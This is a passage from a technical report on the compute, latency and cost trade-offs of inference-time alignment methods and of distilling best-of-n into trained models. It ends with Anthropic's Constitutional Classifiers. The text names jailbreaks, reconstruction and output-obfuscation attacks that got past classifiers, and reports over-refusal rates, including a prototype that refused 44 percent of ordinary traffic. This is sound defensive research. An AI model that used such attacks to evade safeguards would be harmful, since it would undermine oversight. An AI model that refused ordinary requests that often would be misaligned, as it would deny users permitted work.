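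Its main worked example comes from FrontierMath. Solving about 27 percent of the problems took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold at an annual rate. According to an older estimate in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Epoch now considers that work weaker evidence because it does not account for reasoning models and may be especially affected by models tuned for benchmarks.

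A falling price puts a ceiling on what selection can ever cost. If traffic stays level and the extra cost per query falls by a factor *g* each year, then

total future cost of selection = (one year's cost at today's price) / ln g

The multiplier is 0.62 for *g* = 5 and 0.43 for *g* = 10. Training therefore pays for itself only if it costs less than about seven and a half months of selection at today's prices in the first case, or about five months in the second. The small firm that allowed for a week of an engineer's time needed a year to break even at a constant price, so it would never break even if prices fell fivefold a year.

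This overstates the case for waiting, because the 5-to-10-fold decline applies to a given capability level, not a particular model. Much of it comes from moving to newer models. A firm that keeps best-of-n on the same frozen reference model gets only the gains from hardware and serving software, while a firm that switches models gets the rest but has to choose *n* again. Switching is more expensive for the training route, since the firm must also pay for its alignment run again. Epoch also cautions that very small models may never be generally capable, that heavily distilled ones seem more brittle, and that benchmarks may make the decline look faster than it is.

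Developers who always want the strongest model have not seen prices fall this way. OpenAI's *API Pricing* page listed GPT-5.5, the company's flagship in June 2026, at $30 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September at $50.

Traffic changes too. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports, citing the expense-tracking company Ramp, that corporate spending on AI is rising even as token prices fall, because usage is growing faster. If a service's traffic grows fivefold each year while its price per query falls to a fifth, the yearly bill for selection stays the same, the ceiling disappears, and training eventually pays for itself however much it cost.

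## Latency and streaming when answers are selected or guided

The break-even formula includes compute but not the time users wait. Two methods can cost the same per query even though one shows its first word in half a second and the other shows nothing for ten seconds.

### How a server spends time and memory

A model server handles a request in two stages. It reads the whole prompt, then writes the answer one token at a time. Time to first token runs from the moment the user sends the prompt until the first piece of the answer appears, including any time in a queue. Time per token is the gap between one token and the next. For an answer of *m* tokens,

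total time = time to first token + (m − 1) · time per token

If a server takes half a second to produce the first token and 20 milliseconds for each one after that, a 300-token answer takes about 6.5 seconds. Streaming sends each token to the user as the model writes it. People read roughly five tokens a second and the server produces 50, so a user reading along notices only the first half second of delay.

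The server stores intermediate results for every token of the prompt and the answer in a key-value cache to avoid reprocessing them at each step. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at ordinary precision, the cache takes about 130 kilobytes per token, so 120 answers of 1,000 tokens fill about 16 gigabytes, as much as the model's weights. The memory left after loading the weights limits how many answers a GPU can generate at once.

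Generating several answers at once, or batching, raises throughput because a GPU working on a single answer spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and one fetch can serve several answers. In *DNAlign*, Dang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 prompts through Qwen-7B with answers capped at 200 tokens. Running one prompt at a time took 51.1 minutes, or 3.1 seconds per answer. Running them in batches of ten took 10.6 minutes, or 6.3 seconds per batch. Batching let the server process almost five times as many prompts per minute, but each user would have waited about twice as long for an answer.

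### Why best-of-n cannot stream

Under best-of-n, the server can't choose an answer until the reward model has scored all of them, and the reward model needs finished answers. The user therefore waits for the longest of the *n*. Suppose answer lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 300 tokens and a standard deviation of 100. The longest of four averages about 400 tokens, the longest of 16 about 480 and the longest of 64 about 530. On the server above, best-of-16 shows nothing for about ten seconds, plus the time for scoring. The whole reply takes about 50 percent longer than a single answer, but its first word takes twenty times as long to arrive.

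A developer can shorten the wait by capping answer length or by choosing among the first 12 answers to finish. The second method favours short answers, which the reward model may not have been meant to favour.

Generating the answers in parallel keeps the wait from growing in proportion to *n*, as long as they all fit in GPU memory. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, found that an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold 120 answers, so best-of-480 needs four GPUs, or four times the wait on one. A busy server reaches the limit at a much smaller *n* because its users share the memory. If it has room for 120 answers, it can serve 120 users with one answer each or seven users with best-of-16, and other users have to wait.

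Sequential sampling generates fewer answers on average, but some users wait much longer than others. If the server generates answers one at a time until one reaches a fixed score, and one in four does, one user in ten waits for more than eight answers.

The server has to read the prompt only once because all *n* answers share it. For a 10,000-token prompt, the 8B model's cache takes about 1.3 gigabytes. Sixteen separate copies would take 21 gigabytes, which a server avoids by letting all the answers use one copy. Each answer still needs its own compute and memory. The reward model also has to read the prompt, and it can't use the first model's cache because it is a different network.

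Applying best-of-n to short blocks of text is a compromise. The user sees one block at a time, with a pause while the reward model selects the next, and the reward model has to score unfinished text.

### Guided decoding streams, but more slowly

In guided decoding each token is final once the method has chosen it, so the server can send it immediately. The extra work falls on every token instead. At each step of ARGS, the time is

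time for the language model + k · time for the reward model

where *k* is the number of candidate tokens. Khanov and colleagues report that generation took about 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding, with *k* = 10 and a 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model.

That figure depends on the size of the reward model. The OPT experiments used reward models of 125 and 350 million parameters. With ten passes through one of these, each token takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as many operations as with the language model alone, which is consistent with the measured slowdown. In the main LLaMA experiment, the reward model was as large as the language model, so each token took about 11 times as many operations. Khanov and colleagues suggest scoring the ten candidates in one batch, which would keep the time from rising as much as the operations, and using a smaller reward model, which they found made little difference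 to the results.

The slowdown also depends on how many prompts are processed at once. DNAlign adjusts the model's internal state at each token, using up to 100 small corrections from a tiny network that estimates how well the answer will turn out. In the test by Dang and colleagues, this took 2.4 times as long as plain generation with one prompt at a time and 1.2 times as long in batches of ten. RE-Control, an earlier method of the same type, took 1.4 times as long with one prompt at a time and almost no extra time in batches of ten. The correcting network is so small that processing ten answers probably takes little longer than processing one. A slowdown measured on single prompts can therefore be a poor estimate of the slowdown on a busy server.

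AlignBeam (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) guides only the opening of an answer. It is for models that have become less likely to refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning for a field such as medicine or finance. For the first few tokens, usually six, AlignBeam blends the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities with those of a small, well-aligned model. The fine-tuned model then writes the rest alone.

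The faster setting writes one answer and takes about twice as long as plain generation, for about 80 percent of the gain in refusals. The default setting starts three answers with different first tokens, finishes all of them and has a small judge model pick the safest. It takes 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as plain generation. An 8B Llama model went from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds per answer. The 6.6 is doubtful because the paper lists a slowdown of 6.61 for a mathematics model but gives times of 5.6 and 25.8 seconds, a factor of 4.6. The next highest factor, 6.51 for a finance model, was recorded, although the paper reconstructed that model's times in seconds from the factor and the speeds of similar models.

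About 69 percent of AlignBeam's time went into finishing the answers and judging them. For the Llama model, this work took about three and a half times as long as generating a plain answer, which suggests that the software generated the three answers one after another. A server that generated them in parallel would probably narrow the gap.

The judge also prevents streaming. In a test without it, AlignBeam returned the answer whose opening had the highest blended score. Refusals of harmful requests on AdvBench rose from 94.4 to 97.9 percent, but over-refusal on XSTest also rose, from 40.0 to 46.4 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for the unguided model. AlignBeam computes the blended score before it writes the rest of the answer, so a version without the judge could start streaming after the guided tokens. The first word would appear much earlier, but over-refusal would be about six points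 higher.

Chawla and colleagues timed other methods on the same GPU. Proxy tuning, which shifts each token by the difference between a tuned and an untuned small model, took 4.9 to 5.4 times as long as plain generation. Forcing each answer to begin with a fixed phrase took 2.4 to 3.2 times as long. A fixed phrase adds almost no computation, so longer answers or the test software probably account for part of every slowdown they list.

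| Method | Time relative to plain generation | Tested on | Can it stream? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, 10 candidates | about 1.9 | OPT, 2.7B | yes |
| RE-Control | 1.4 singly, about 1.0 in batches of ten | Qwen, 7B | yes |
| DNAlign | 2.4 singly, 1.2 in batches of ten | Qwen, 7B | yes |
| AlignBeam, one answer | about 2 | 7B and 8B models | yes, after the opening |
| AlignBeam, three answers and a judge | 4.6 to 6.6 | 7B and 8B models | no |
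| Proxy tuning | 4.9 to 5.4 | Qwen3, 8B | yes |

If a server generates 50 tokens a second, a twofold slowdown reduces that to 25, which is still about five times reading speed. Proxy tuning would reduce it to nine or ten tokens a second, slow enough that a reader skimming for the answer would start to notice.

### Speculative Rejection

Speculative Rejection selects an answer the way best-of-n does, but tries to stop generating answers early if they have no chance of being selected. It assumes that a reward model's score for the first part of an answer roughly predicts its score for the whole. Sun and colleagues checked this by drawing 1,000 answers to one prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scoring each after 256 tokens and again at the end. The two scores were clearly correlated. If the eventual winner's early score had been known in advance, stopping every answer that scored below it at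 256 tokens would have saved about 85 percent of the tokens and returned the same answer.

No server knows that cutoff in advance, so the method uses memory to decide when to cut:

1. Start far more answers than the GPU could ever finish, perhaps 5,000.
2. Write them all in parallel until memory is nearly full.
3. Score every partial answer with the reward model and drop a fixed fraction, such as the lowest-scoring half.
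4. Continue with the rest until memory fills again, and repeat.
5. Return the finished answer with the highest score.

Suppose 40 gigabytes are free for the 8B model's cache, enough for about 305,000 tokens. Five thousand answers fill it when each reaches 61 tokens. Dropping half of them frees half the memory, so the remaining 2,500 can grow to 122 tokens before the cache fills again. Repeating this gives further rounds at 244, 488 and 976 tokens. By the last round, the server has generated about a fifth of the tokens that 5,000 full answers would need.

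A reward model's score for an unfinished answer can be wrong, for example when a good answer opens with a question. In ARGS, such an error changes the text the user receives, while in Speculative Rejection it only removes a candidate, because the reward model scores the returned answer in full. Speculative Rejection still cannot stream, because it chooses the answer only at the end.

With Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, Speculative Rejection on one H100 reached a reward that best-of-*n* needed 16 to 32 GPUs, or 1,920 to 3,840 answers, to match. One condition for this saving is that *n* would otherwise be in the hundreds or thousands. Best-of-16 already fits easily on one GPU, and the experiments started at *n* = 120. Most of the direct comparisons with trained models described earlier used 20 to 128 answers.

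The gains also depend on answers being long. An answer that finishes after 100 tokens goes through only one rejection round in the example above. Sun and colleagues saw smaller gains on Llama-3-8B-Instruct than on the base models and attribute this to its shorter answers. In a side experiment that selected answers by the model's own probability instead of a reward, the method took about 2.4 times as long as best-of-120 on the Instruct model but about the same time on the base model. Companies deploy instruction-tuned models, so the smaller gains are more relevant.

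Sun and colleagues also wrote an efficient system for their own method but ran the best-of-n baseline with the standard generation function of a popular software library. They acknowledge that part of the speedup on Mistral-7B comes from this function handling that model poorly. A production server would probably run best-of-n faster.

The last condition is that the GPU is otherwise idle. Speculative Rejection fills memory that best-of-n leaves empty early in generation. On a busy server, other users' requests would occupy that memory, and a query that takes over the whole GPU makes those users wait.

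Higher scores from a larger pool can also mean over-optimization, so the team had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers with those of best-of-120. The win rates were mixed:

| Model | Best-of-1,920 | Best-of-3,840 | Speculative Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.2% | 76.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.6% | 59.2% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 51.9% | 53.4% | 55.5% |

On the Instruct model, choosing from 32 times as many answers won only 53 percent of comparisons with best-of-120, so a more efficient way to produce a very large pool gained little there. On Llama-3-8B, Speculative Rejection won by far more than a larger pool would explain, since best-of-n had already stopped improving. The cause is unclear.

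### Learnable Chernoff Baselines

Best-of-*n* at least doubles the compute per query, because *n* must be at least two. In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) seek finer control over this compute, with a guarantee. They target the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, in which each answer's probability rises or falls with its reward.

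An exact but wasteful way to reach it is rejection sampling. The frozen model proposes the next step of its output, and the method accepts the proposal with probability

e^(v − B)

where *v* is an estimate of how good the finished output will be if it continues from there, and *B* is the highest value possible. If the method rejects the proposal, the model draws another. When *B* is 3 and a typical *v* is 0, the method accepts about one proposal in 20.

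Learnable Chernoff Baselines replace the fixed *B* with one that depends on the output so far:

1. Run the frozen model many times, storing the intermediate stages and the final rewards.
2. Train a value model on these runs to estimate *v* from any intermediate stage.
3. Learn a baseline *B* for each stage, set so that *v* exceeds it with probability at most δ, a number the developer chooses.
4. At run time, propose and accept steps as before, with the learned baseline in place of the fixed one.

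If the baseline at some stage is 0.5 instead of 3, the method accepts a proposal with *v* = 0 about 61 percent of the time, so it needs fewer than two tries on average. When *v* exceeds the baseline, accuracy suffers because the acceptance probability cannot go above 1, and the best proposals get less of a boost than they should. A larger δ makes this more common but speeds up sampling. Madhow and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error that grows with δ and with the number of steps. The method leaves the generator's weights unchanged, but its first three stages, which run only once, still require a training run.

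The large savings come from a toy problem in which a diffusion model, which refines random noise in steps, generated points on a plane. Only about one point in a thousand had any reward. The new method matched rejection sampling with the equivalent of 5.5 model runs per output instead of 69, which is the 12.5-fold saving. Best-of-n needed about seven times as many queries as the new method for similar alignment.

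The savings were smaller on language. The test used LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts with a blank answer and fills in words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. One task asked for a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C. The unguided model averaged a reward of 0.77 out of 1. Best-of-2 reached 0.89 at twice the compute, while the new method reached 0.89 at 1.21 times the compute and 0.92 at 1.59 times. The new method therefore used 20 to 40 percent less compute than best-of-2, and the margins of error on the three guided scores overlap.

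In a second task, the method also beat best-of-n at equal compute on 102 prompts it had not trained on. All asked for a polite but firm refusal in the same sentence pattern, so the test shows little about open-ended conversation. Madhow and colleagues say their experiments validate the theory and that larger tests remain to be done.

Madhow and colleagues count queries to the generator, not seconds. The count excludes the value model, which was small in the second language task, at about 82 million parameters. Their theory also covers ordinary models that generate text token by token. If the method worked with those models, the server could stream each token once it was accepted, but the text would arrive unevenly because some tokens would need more tries than others.

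### Choosing a method for the job

Live chat needs a quick first word and then text that appears faster than the user reads. A trained model with ordinary streaming provides both, and so does light guidance with a small reward model. Best-of-n is tolerable for short replies, since 40 tokens take less than a second to write. Its delay also matters less when the model writes hidden reasoning first, because 8,000 reasoning tokens at 20 milliseconds each already take 160 seconds, although waiting for the longest of 16 chains of reasoning can add a lot to that. A streaming safety classifier, which checks text as it appears, can run alongside any of these methods.

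Voice assistants need to start speaking quickly but can generate the rest of the answer more slowly. A one-second pause sounds wrong in conversation, but speech uses only three or four tokens a second, so listeners would not notice even a fivefold slowdown per token. If the speech software waits for a complete sentence before speaking, the server can apply best-of-n to each sentence with little extra delay, provided that the reward model can judge a sentence on its own.

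In batch jobs nobody is waiting, so only the total compute matters. Best-of-n fits well, and slowdowns measured in batches of ten are a better guide than those measured on single prompts. Speculative Rejection is worth trying if the answers are long and the job needs hundreds of samples.

Delays add up in long agent runs, where a model takes many actions in a row. If best-of-16 adds 3.5 seconds to each of 50 steps, the run ends almost three minutes later. Sharing the prompt among candidates matters most here, because the record of a run can reach 100,000 tokens, or 13 gigabytes of cache in the 8B model. The system also has to choose a candidate before it acts, since it can send only one version of an email, for example. A sensible plan is to use selection only for irreversible steps and let the trained model handle the rest.

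Operators usually watch the 95th percentile of each timing, the value that only one request in 20 exceeds, because averages hide the slowest cases. Each method has its own way of going wrong:

| Method | What goes wrong | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | the longest answer holds up the reply | time to first token approaches total time, worst at the 95th percentile |
| Best-of-n under heavy traffic | each request takes the room of *n* | longer queues, while time per token changes less |
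| Guided decoding | the reward model slows every step | time per token rises, while time to first token barely changes |
| AlignBeam, one answer | two models run during the opening | a slow first few tokens, then normal speed |
| Speculative Rejection | one query fills the GPU | memory stays near its limit and other requests wait |
| Learnable Chernoff Baselines | some steps need many proposals | uneven gaps between steps, with spikes at the 95th percentile |

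## Training a model to reproduce or support run-time selection

Developers can combine training and run-time selection in two ways. In distillation, they train the model until one answer is about as good as the best of *n*, so a single training run replaces the extra computation on every query. In selection-aware training, they still draw *n* answers per query after launch, but they train the model so that the best of those answers is better.

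### Best-of-n as a training target

Distilling best-of-n requires knowing how often it would return each answer. The approximation n · uⁿ⁻¹ assumes that the model almost never repeats an answer. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derived an exact formula that allows for repeats. For an answer *y*, let p≤ be the chance that a random reference answer scores no higher than *y*, p< the chance that it scores lower, and *s* the ratio p< / p≤. Then

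P(best-of-n returns y) = π_ref(y) · p≤ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + s + s² + … + sⁿ⁻¹)

Suppose a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. For the better answer, p≤ is 1 and *s* is 0.5, so best-of-2 returns it with probability 0.5 · 1 · 1.5, or 75 percent. This is correct because both draws miss it 25 percent of the time. When every answer is improbable, *s* is close to 1 and the sum is close to *n*, so the formula reduces to the approximation.

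The formula also shows that, apart from the small correction for repeats, the best-of-n distribution is the solution of the RLHF objective with reward log p≤ and penalty β = 1/(n − 1). Raising *n* is like loosening the penalty. Because of the logarithm, this reward gives more weight to avoiding bad answers than to finding excellent ones. Moving from rank 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the reward, while moving from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.11.

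BOND trains the model to match the best-of-*n* distribution by minimizing KL divergence in both directions. One direction amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-*n* answers, which teaches the model to cover everything selection might return but can spread its probability too widely. The other uses reinforcement learning on the log-rank reward, which concentrates probability on answers that selection returns often but can make the model's answers less varied. On a summarization task with *n* = 8, weighting the two equally reduced both divergences, and fine-tuning alone achieved lower reward.

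### BoNBoN

BoNBoN, the method Gui and colleagues propose alongside their optimality result, needs no reinforcement learning. The developer draws *n* answers to each training prompt and keeps the best and the worst. One part of the objective fine-tunes the model on the best answers. The other is a DPO-style comparison that pushes the log-probability gap between best and worst towards its value under best-of-n. That gap should exceed the reference model's by an average of

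(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

or about 18 nats at *n* = 8. Because the formula fixes this target, the developer doesn't have to search for a penalty strength.

Fine-tuning on the best answers alone barely improved on the reference model. Training only on the comparison between the best and worst answers can reach its target by making both less likely, as long as the worst answer's probability falls further. In practice, the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. Adding a little fine-tuning on the best answers prevented this.

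### How much of the gain survives

Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. On single-turn dialogue with *n* = 8, one answer from the trained model beat one from the reference model around 85 percent of the time. Best-of-8 would in theory win 8/9 (89 percent) of the time. The reference model would win 50 percent of the time against itself, so distillation kept about nine tenths of the gain from best-of-8. DPO and the closely related IPO could match BoNBoN's win rate only with much larger side effects, in some cases nearly doubling the average answer length.

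The nine-tenths figure is probably an upper estimate for real use. Gui and colleagues used a ready-made reward model as the true standard of quality, both to label the training data and to judge the results. In a real system the reward model is sometimes wrong, and distillation copies its mistakes. Gui and colleagues also tested only one small model at a modest *n*.

Such a run needs little sampling. For the summarization task, eight answers to each of 14,764 prompts come to about 118,000 answers. Best-of-8 generates seven extra answers per live query, so it would match that total after about 17,000 queries. By the operation counts used earlier for InstructGPT, and leaving out the prompt text, one training pass over the best and worst answers takes about as much compute as the sampling. That puts the break-even volume near 34,000 queries, not counting any failed runs.

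### Distilling in rounds

When *n* is large, distillation takes a lot of compute, since each best-of-n example requires *n* draws, and errors in the estimated ranks matter more. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by distilling best-of-2 repeatedly. Applying best-of-2 to a model that already reproduces best-of-2 gives best-of-4, and ten rounds give best-of-1,024.

J-BOND, the practical version of BOND, draws three answers per training prompt at each step, one from the model being trained and two from an "anchor" model, a slowly updated average of the trained model's past weights. It fine-tunes the model on the better anchor answer. It also gives the model's own answer a reward of −log 16 if that answer scores below both anchor answers, and zero otherwise. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log(16)/4 = log 0.5, which equals its log-rank.

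On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, J-BOND reached a better trade-off between reward and KL than an ordinary reinforcement-learning method run at four penalty strengths. J-BOND samples 50% more answers per step than that method, which drew two per prompt, but a developer who would otherwise run all four settings saves more than this extra sampling. Google used J-BOND for released models including Gemma 1.1.

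*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) aims to reach the same end point as iterated distillation with less computation. It shows that repeated best-of-n converges to the equilibrium of a game in which two models answer the same prompt and each maximizes the logarithm of its win rate. WIND uses the win rate itself instead of its logarithm. When the KL penalty is small, the two games have almost the same solution, and the win rate is much easier to estimate. Two answers per prompt are enough, because each comparison gives a noisy estimate of the win rate and training averages out the noise.

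Yang and colleagues ran three rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 20,000 prompts per round and 16 A100 GPUs. They report that WIND used less computation than a J-BOND variant and SPPO, another method that trains a model against itself. The quality results are less decisive: WIND finished at 77.2 percent on GSM8K, against 76.1 for J-BOND and 74.9 for SPPO, but the margin of error on 1,319 problems is over two points. They say the rival methods got worse with more rounds, yet SPPO improved steadily on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and ended ahead of WIND. None of these tests compares the distilled model with actual best-of-n, so they don't show whether the nine tenths holds at larger scale.

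### Why the best single-answer model is not the best one to sample from

Suppose model A always writes answers worth 70 points, while model B's answers are worth 90 half the time and 30 otherwise. With one answer per query, A is better because B averages only 60. With best-of-4 and an accurate reward model, A still gets 70, but B gets 90 unless all four answers are poor, and averages about 86. Ordinary training pushes models towards A, but training a model to avoid bad answers is redundant when selection will discard them anyway.

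Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, turn this into a change of reward. They prove that for any run-time procedure there is a transformed reward for which standard RLHF produces the best model to use with that procedure. Finding the exact transformation is impractical for a real model, but for best-of-n a good approximation takes three steps:

1. Draw 100 answers to each training prompt from the reference model, and replace every reward score with its rank *u* among them.
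2. Pass the rank through a function suited to the procedure, such as e^(10u) for best-of-4.
3. Run ordinary RLHF on the result.

If the reward is e^(10u), where u is the rank, moving from rank 0.9 to 1 raises it 55 times as much as moving from 0.5 to 0.6. By contrast, the log-rank reward behind BOND rises fastest at the lowest ranks. Once scores are ranks, the theoretical win rate and KL no longer depend on the particular model or reward model, so the developer can choose the function by calculation, without training runs.

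The tests compared InfAlign with methods that included BOND and BoNBoN, using a PaLM-2 model on dialogue and summarization. They measured how often best-of-4 on the trained model beat best-of-4 on the reference model. InfAlign's win rate was up to 3 percent higher than the best competing method's on helpfulness and up to 8 percent higher on summaries. These are the largest gaps along curves of win rate against KL, so a typical gain is smaller. A larger PaLM-2 model judged the answers, and it agrees with human labels about 77 percent of the time. For repeated-sampling attacks, InfAlign reversed the function to improve the worst of four answers, and gained up to 5 percent on harmlessness.

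Ranking against 100 answers takes a lot of compute. At the OpenRLHF speeds for a 7-billion-parameter model, 100 answers to each of 80,000 prompts would take more than 2,200 GPU-hours, compared with 164 for the whole RLHF run. The developer can reuse the ranks in later runs until the reference model or the reward model changes.

### Evidence from mathematics and code

*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) builds selection into training. The method samples several answers, uses a verifier (a model that scores answers for correctness) to pick one, and updates the weights according to whether that answer was right. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this raised the best-of-32 accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma from 26.8 to 30.8 percent. Single-answer accuracy also rose, from 22 to 26 percent, so training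 for selection need not make individual answers worse.

The verifier limits what this can achieve. Before training, at least one of the 32 answers was correct on 60 percent of the problems, but best-of-32 returned a correct answer on fewer than half of those problems. A better verifier could gain far more than four points. Versions trained on true correctness and then used with the verifier at run time did substantially worse than the version trained with that same verifier.

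Programmers can often test every candidate, in which case the useful measure is the share of problems for which at least one of the *n* answers works. On HumanEval, a coding test, Chow and colleagues raised this share from 61.6 to 67.1 percent with 16 attempts per problem, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8 percent.

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, get a similar effect by reweighting the training examples, without extra sampling. If *p* is the model's chance of solving a problem in one try, the weight in fine-tuning is

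n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

At *n* = 64, a problem the model solves once in 100 attempts gets a weight of 0.72, and one it solves once in 20 gets 0.13. A problem it solves half the time gets a weight near zero, because at least one of the 64 attempts is almost certain to succeed. The table gives the percentage of MATH problems that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model solved in at least one of its attempts.

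| Training | 1 attempt | 4 | 8 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.8 | 29.6 | 37.9 | 59.8 |
| Weighted for 4 | 15.2 | 30.5 | 39.9 | 63.8 |
| Weighted for 16 | 14.5 | 30.1 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| Weighted for 64 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 38.7 | 67.6 |

The model weighted for 64 attempts performed worse than the ordinary model with four or fewer attempts and better with eight or more. When the system instead took a majority vote among the answers, the gains were only 1.0 to 2.3 points, with standard errors near 2.

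These results apply only partly to alignment. Problems in mathematics and code have right answers, whereas a reward model's rating of a reply's helpfulness or harmlessness is uncertain. Balashankar and colleagues also object that Chow and colleagues' objective has no KL penalty, so nothing in it keeps training from degrading the model's other abilities.

### How each goes wrong

Distillation copies the reward model's errors into the weights. In the earlier example of a reward model that overrates one bad answer in a thousand, a perfect copy of best-of-16 gives a bad answer in 1.6 percent of single draws, as often as best-of-16 itself. A developer who uses run-time selection can fix this by replacing the reward model, but after distillation the developer has to train again. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that BOND is less vulnerable to reward model errors because it uses ranks, which remove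 the influence of extreme scores, but ranks don't help when the reward model puts answers in the wrong order.

Distilling in rounds can also over-optimize the reward, since each round of best-of-2 doubles the effective *n*. Sessa and colleagues present it as an advantage that J-BOND keeps raising the reward without the developer fixing *n* in advance, but the developer needs real outcomes to know when to stop.

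The benefit of selection-aware training depends on how the model is run after launch. If an operator draws fewer samples at busy hours, users may get single answers from a model whose training sacrificed some single-answer quality. Replacing the verifier can also reduce the gain. The e^(10u) reward has another weakness because it is largest for the highest-ranked answers, where an over-optimized reward model is least reliable.

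### Which to use

Distillation makes sense when query volume is high and the reference model, the reward model and the rules for good answers will stay the same long enough to recover the cost of the run. The small firm in the break-even example needed about 36,000 queries to recover the cost of an RLHF run compared with using best-of-16. If distillation costs about the same and the firm rewrites its rules every month, 1,000 queries a day is too few. Best-of-n is then cheaper, since the firm has to update only the reward model. Distillation also suits live chat at lower volumes, because the distilled model generates only one answer and can stream it.

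Training for selection makes sense when the developer can draw several samples per query, as in batch jobs or high-stakes decisions, and can commit to a verifier and a value of *n*. That value can be rough, since the functions that Balashankar and colleagues chose for two and four samples also beat the rival methods at 32. The gains are a few percent, so a developer with a weak reward model should improve it first.

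A service with heavy traffic and a small share of sensitive queries can use a distilled model for every query and draw extra answers only for the sensitive ones. In theory, choosing the best of four answers from a perfect copy of best-of-8 is equivalent to best-of-32 on the reference model. If the same reward model is used for both distillation and the final selection, its errors also grow as they would under best-of-32, so the final selection should use a different reward model.

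## What safety classifiers cost in production

A developer who only wants to stop dangerous answers can use a safety classifier to screen the single answer the model writes, instead of generating several and choosing among them. Safety classifiers are probably the run-time method that large developers use most. More protection usually means more refusals or more compute, so the three have to be assessed together.

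### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic trained from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generated example questions and answers for each item on the list. The team trained the classifiers on these examples after varying them through translation, paraphrase and known styles of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards). One classifier reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, estimates after each token how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and stops the output if the estimate passes a threshold.

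The team built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. The team assembled the test attacks automatically and included kinds absent from the training data. The classifiers cut the share of successful attacks from 86 percent to under 5 percent, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later gave as 4.4 percent. They added 23.7 percent to inference compute and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, with a margin of error of about 0.17 percentage points either way.

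The study's best-known result comes from an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants in a bounty program spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to get it to answer ten forbidden questions in detail, and none of their reports succeeded on all ten. The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product. The later classifiers, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, were tested only against automated attacks.

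The refusal rate also depends on how much the rules cover. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, the system refused about 1.74 percent of production traffic, more than four times the increase in refusals caused by the chemical-only version.

One test in the study compares classifiers with training by replaying a tenth of the prompts from the bounty program against several versions of the model. A version trained only to be helpful gave harmful answers to about 16 percent of the prompts, and a version with the usual harmlessness training did so for about 14 percent. Adding the prompt classifier to the harmlessness-trained version reduced the rate to 2 percent, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5 percent. The harmlessness training was general, however, so the test does not show what training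 aimed at these attacks would have achieved.

### The two-stage version

Later testing found that two kinds of attack, reconstruction and output obfuscation, got past classifiers that read the prompt and the answer separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with its prompt. It let through fewer attacks but took 50 percent more compute, so the team looked for ways to run it less often.

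Their answer was a cascade. A cheap first stage reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to an expensive second stage, which decides whether to block. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a fraction *f* of traffic reaches the second stage, then

average cost = c₁ + f · c₂

A false alarm in the first stage uses extra compute instead of causing a refusal, so the developer can set its threshold low. In the first cascade, the first-stage model cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. With c₂ = 1, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The final version used a probe for the first stage, which costs almost nothing, and passed on about 5.5 percent, for an average of 0.055. That is about an eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the saving the paper reports.

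| System | Compute, with the older design as 100 | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Two-model cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

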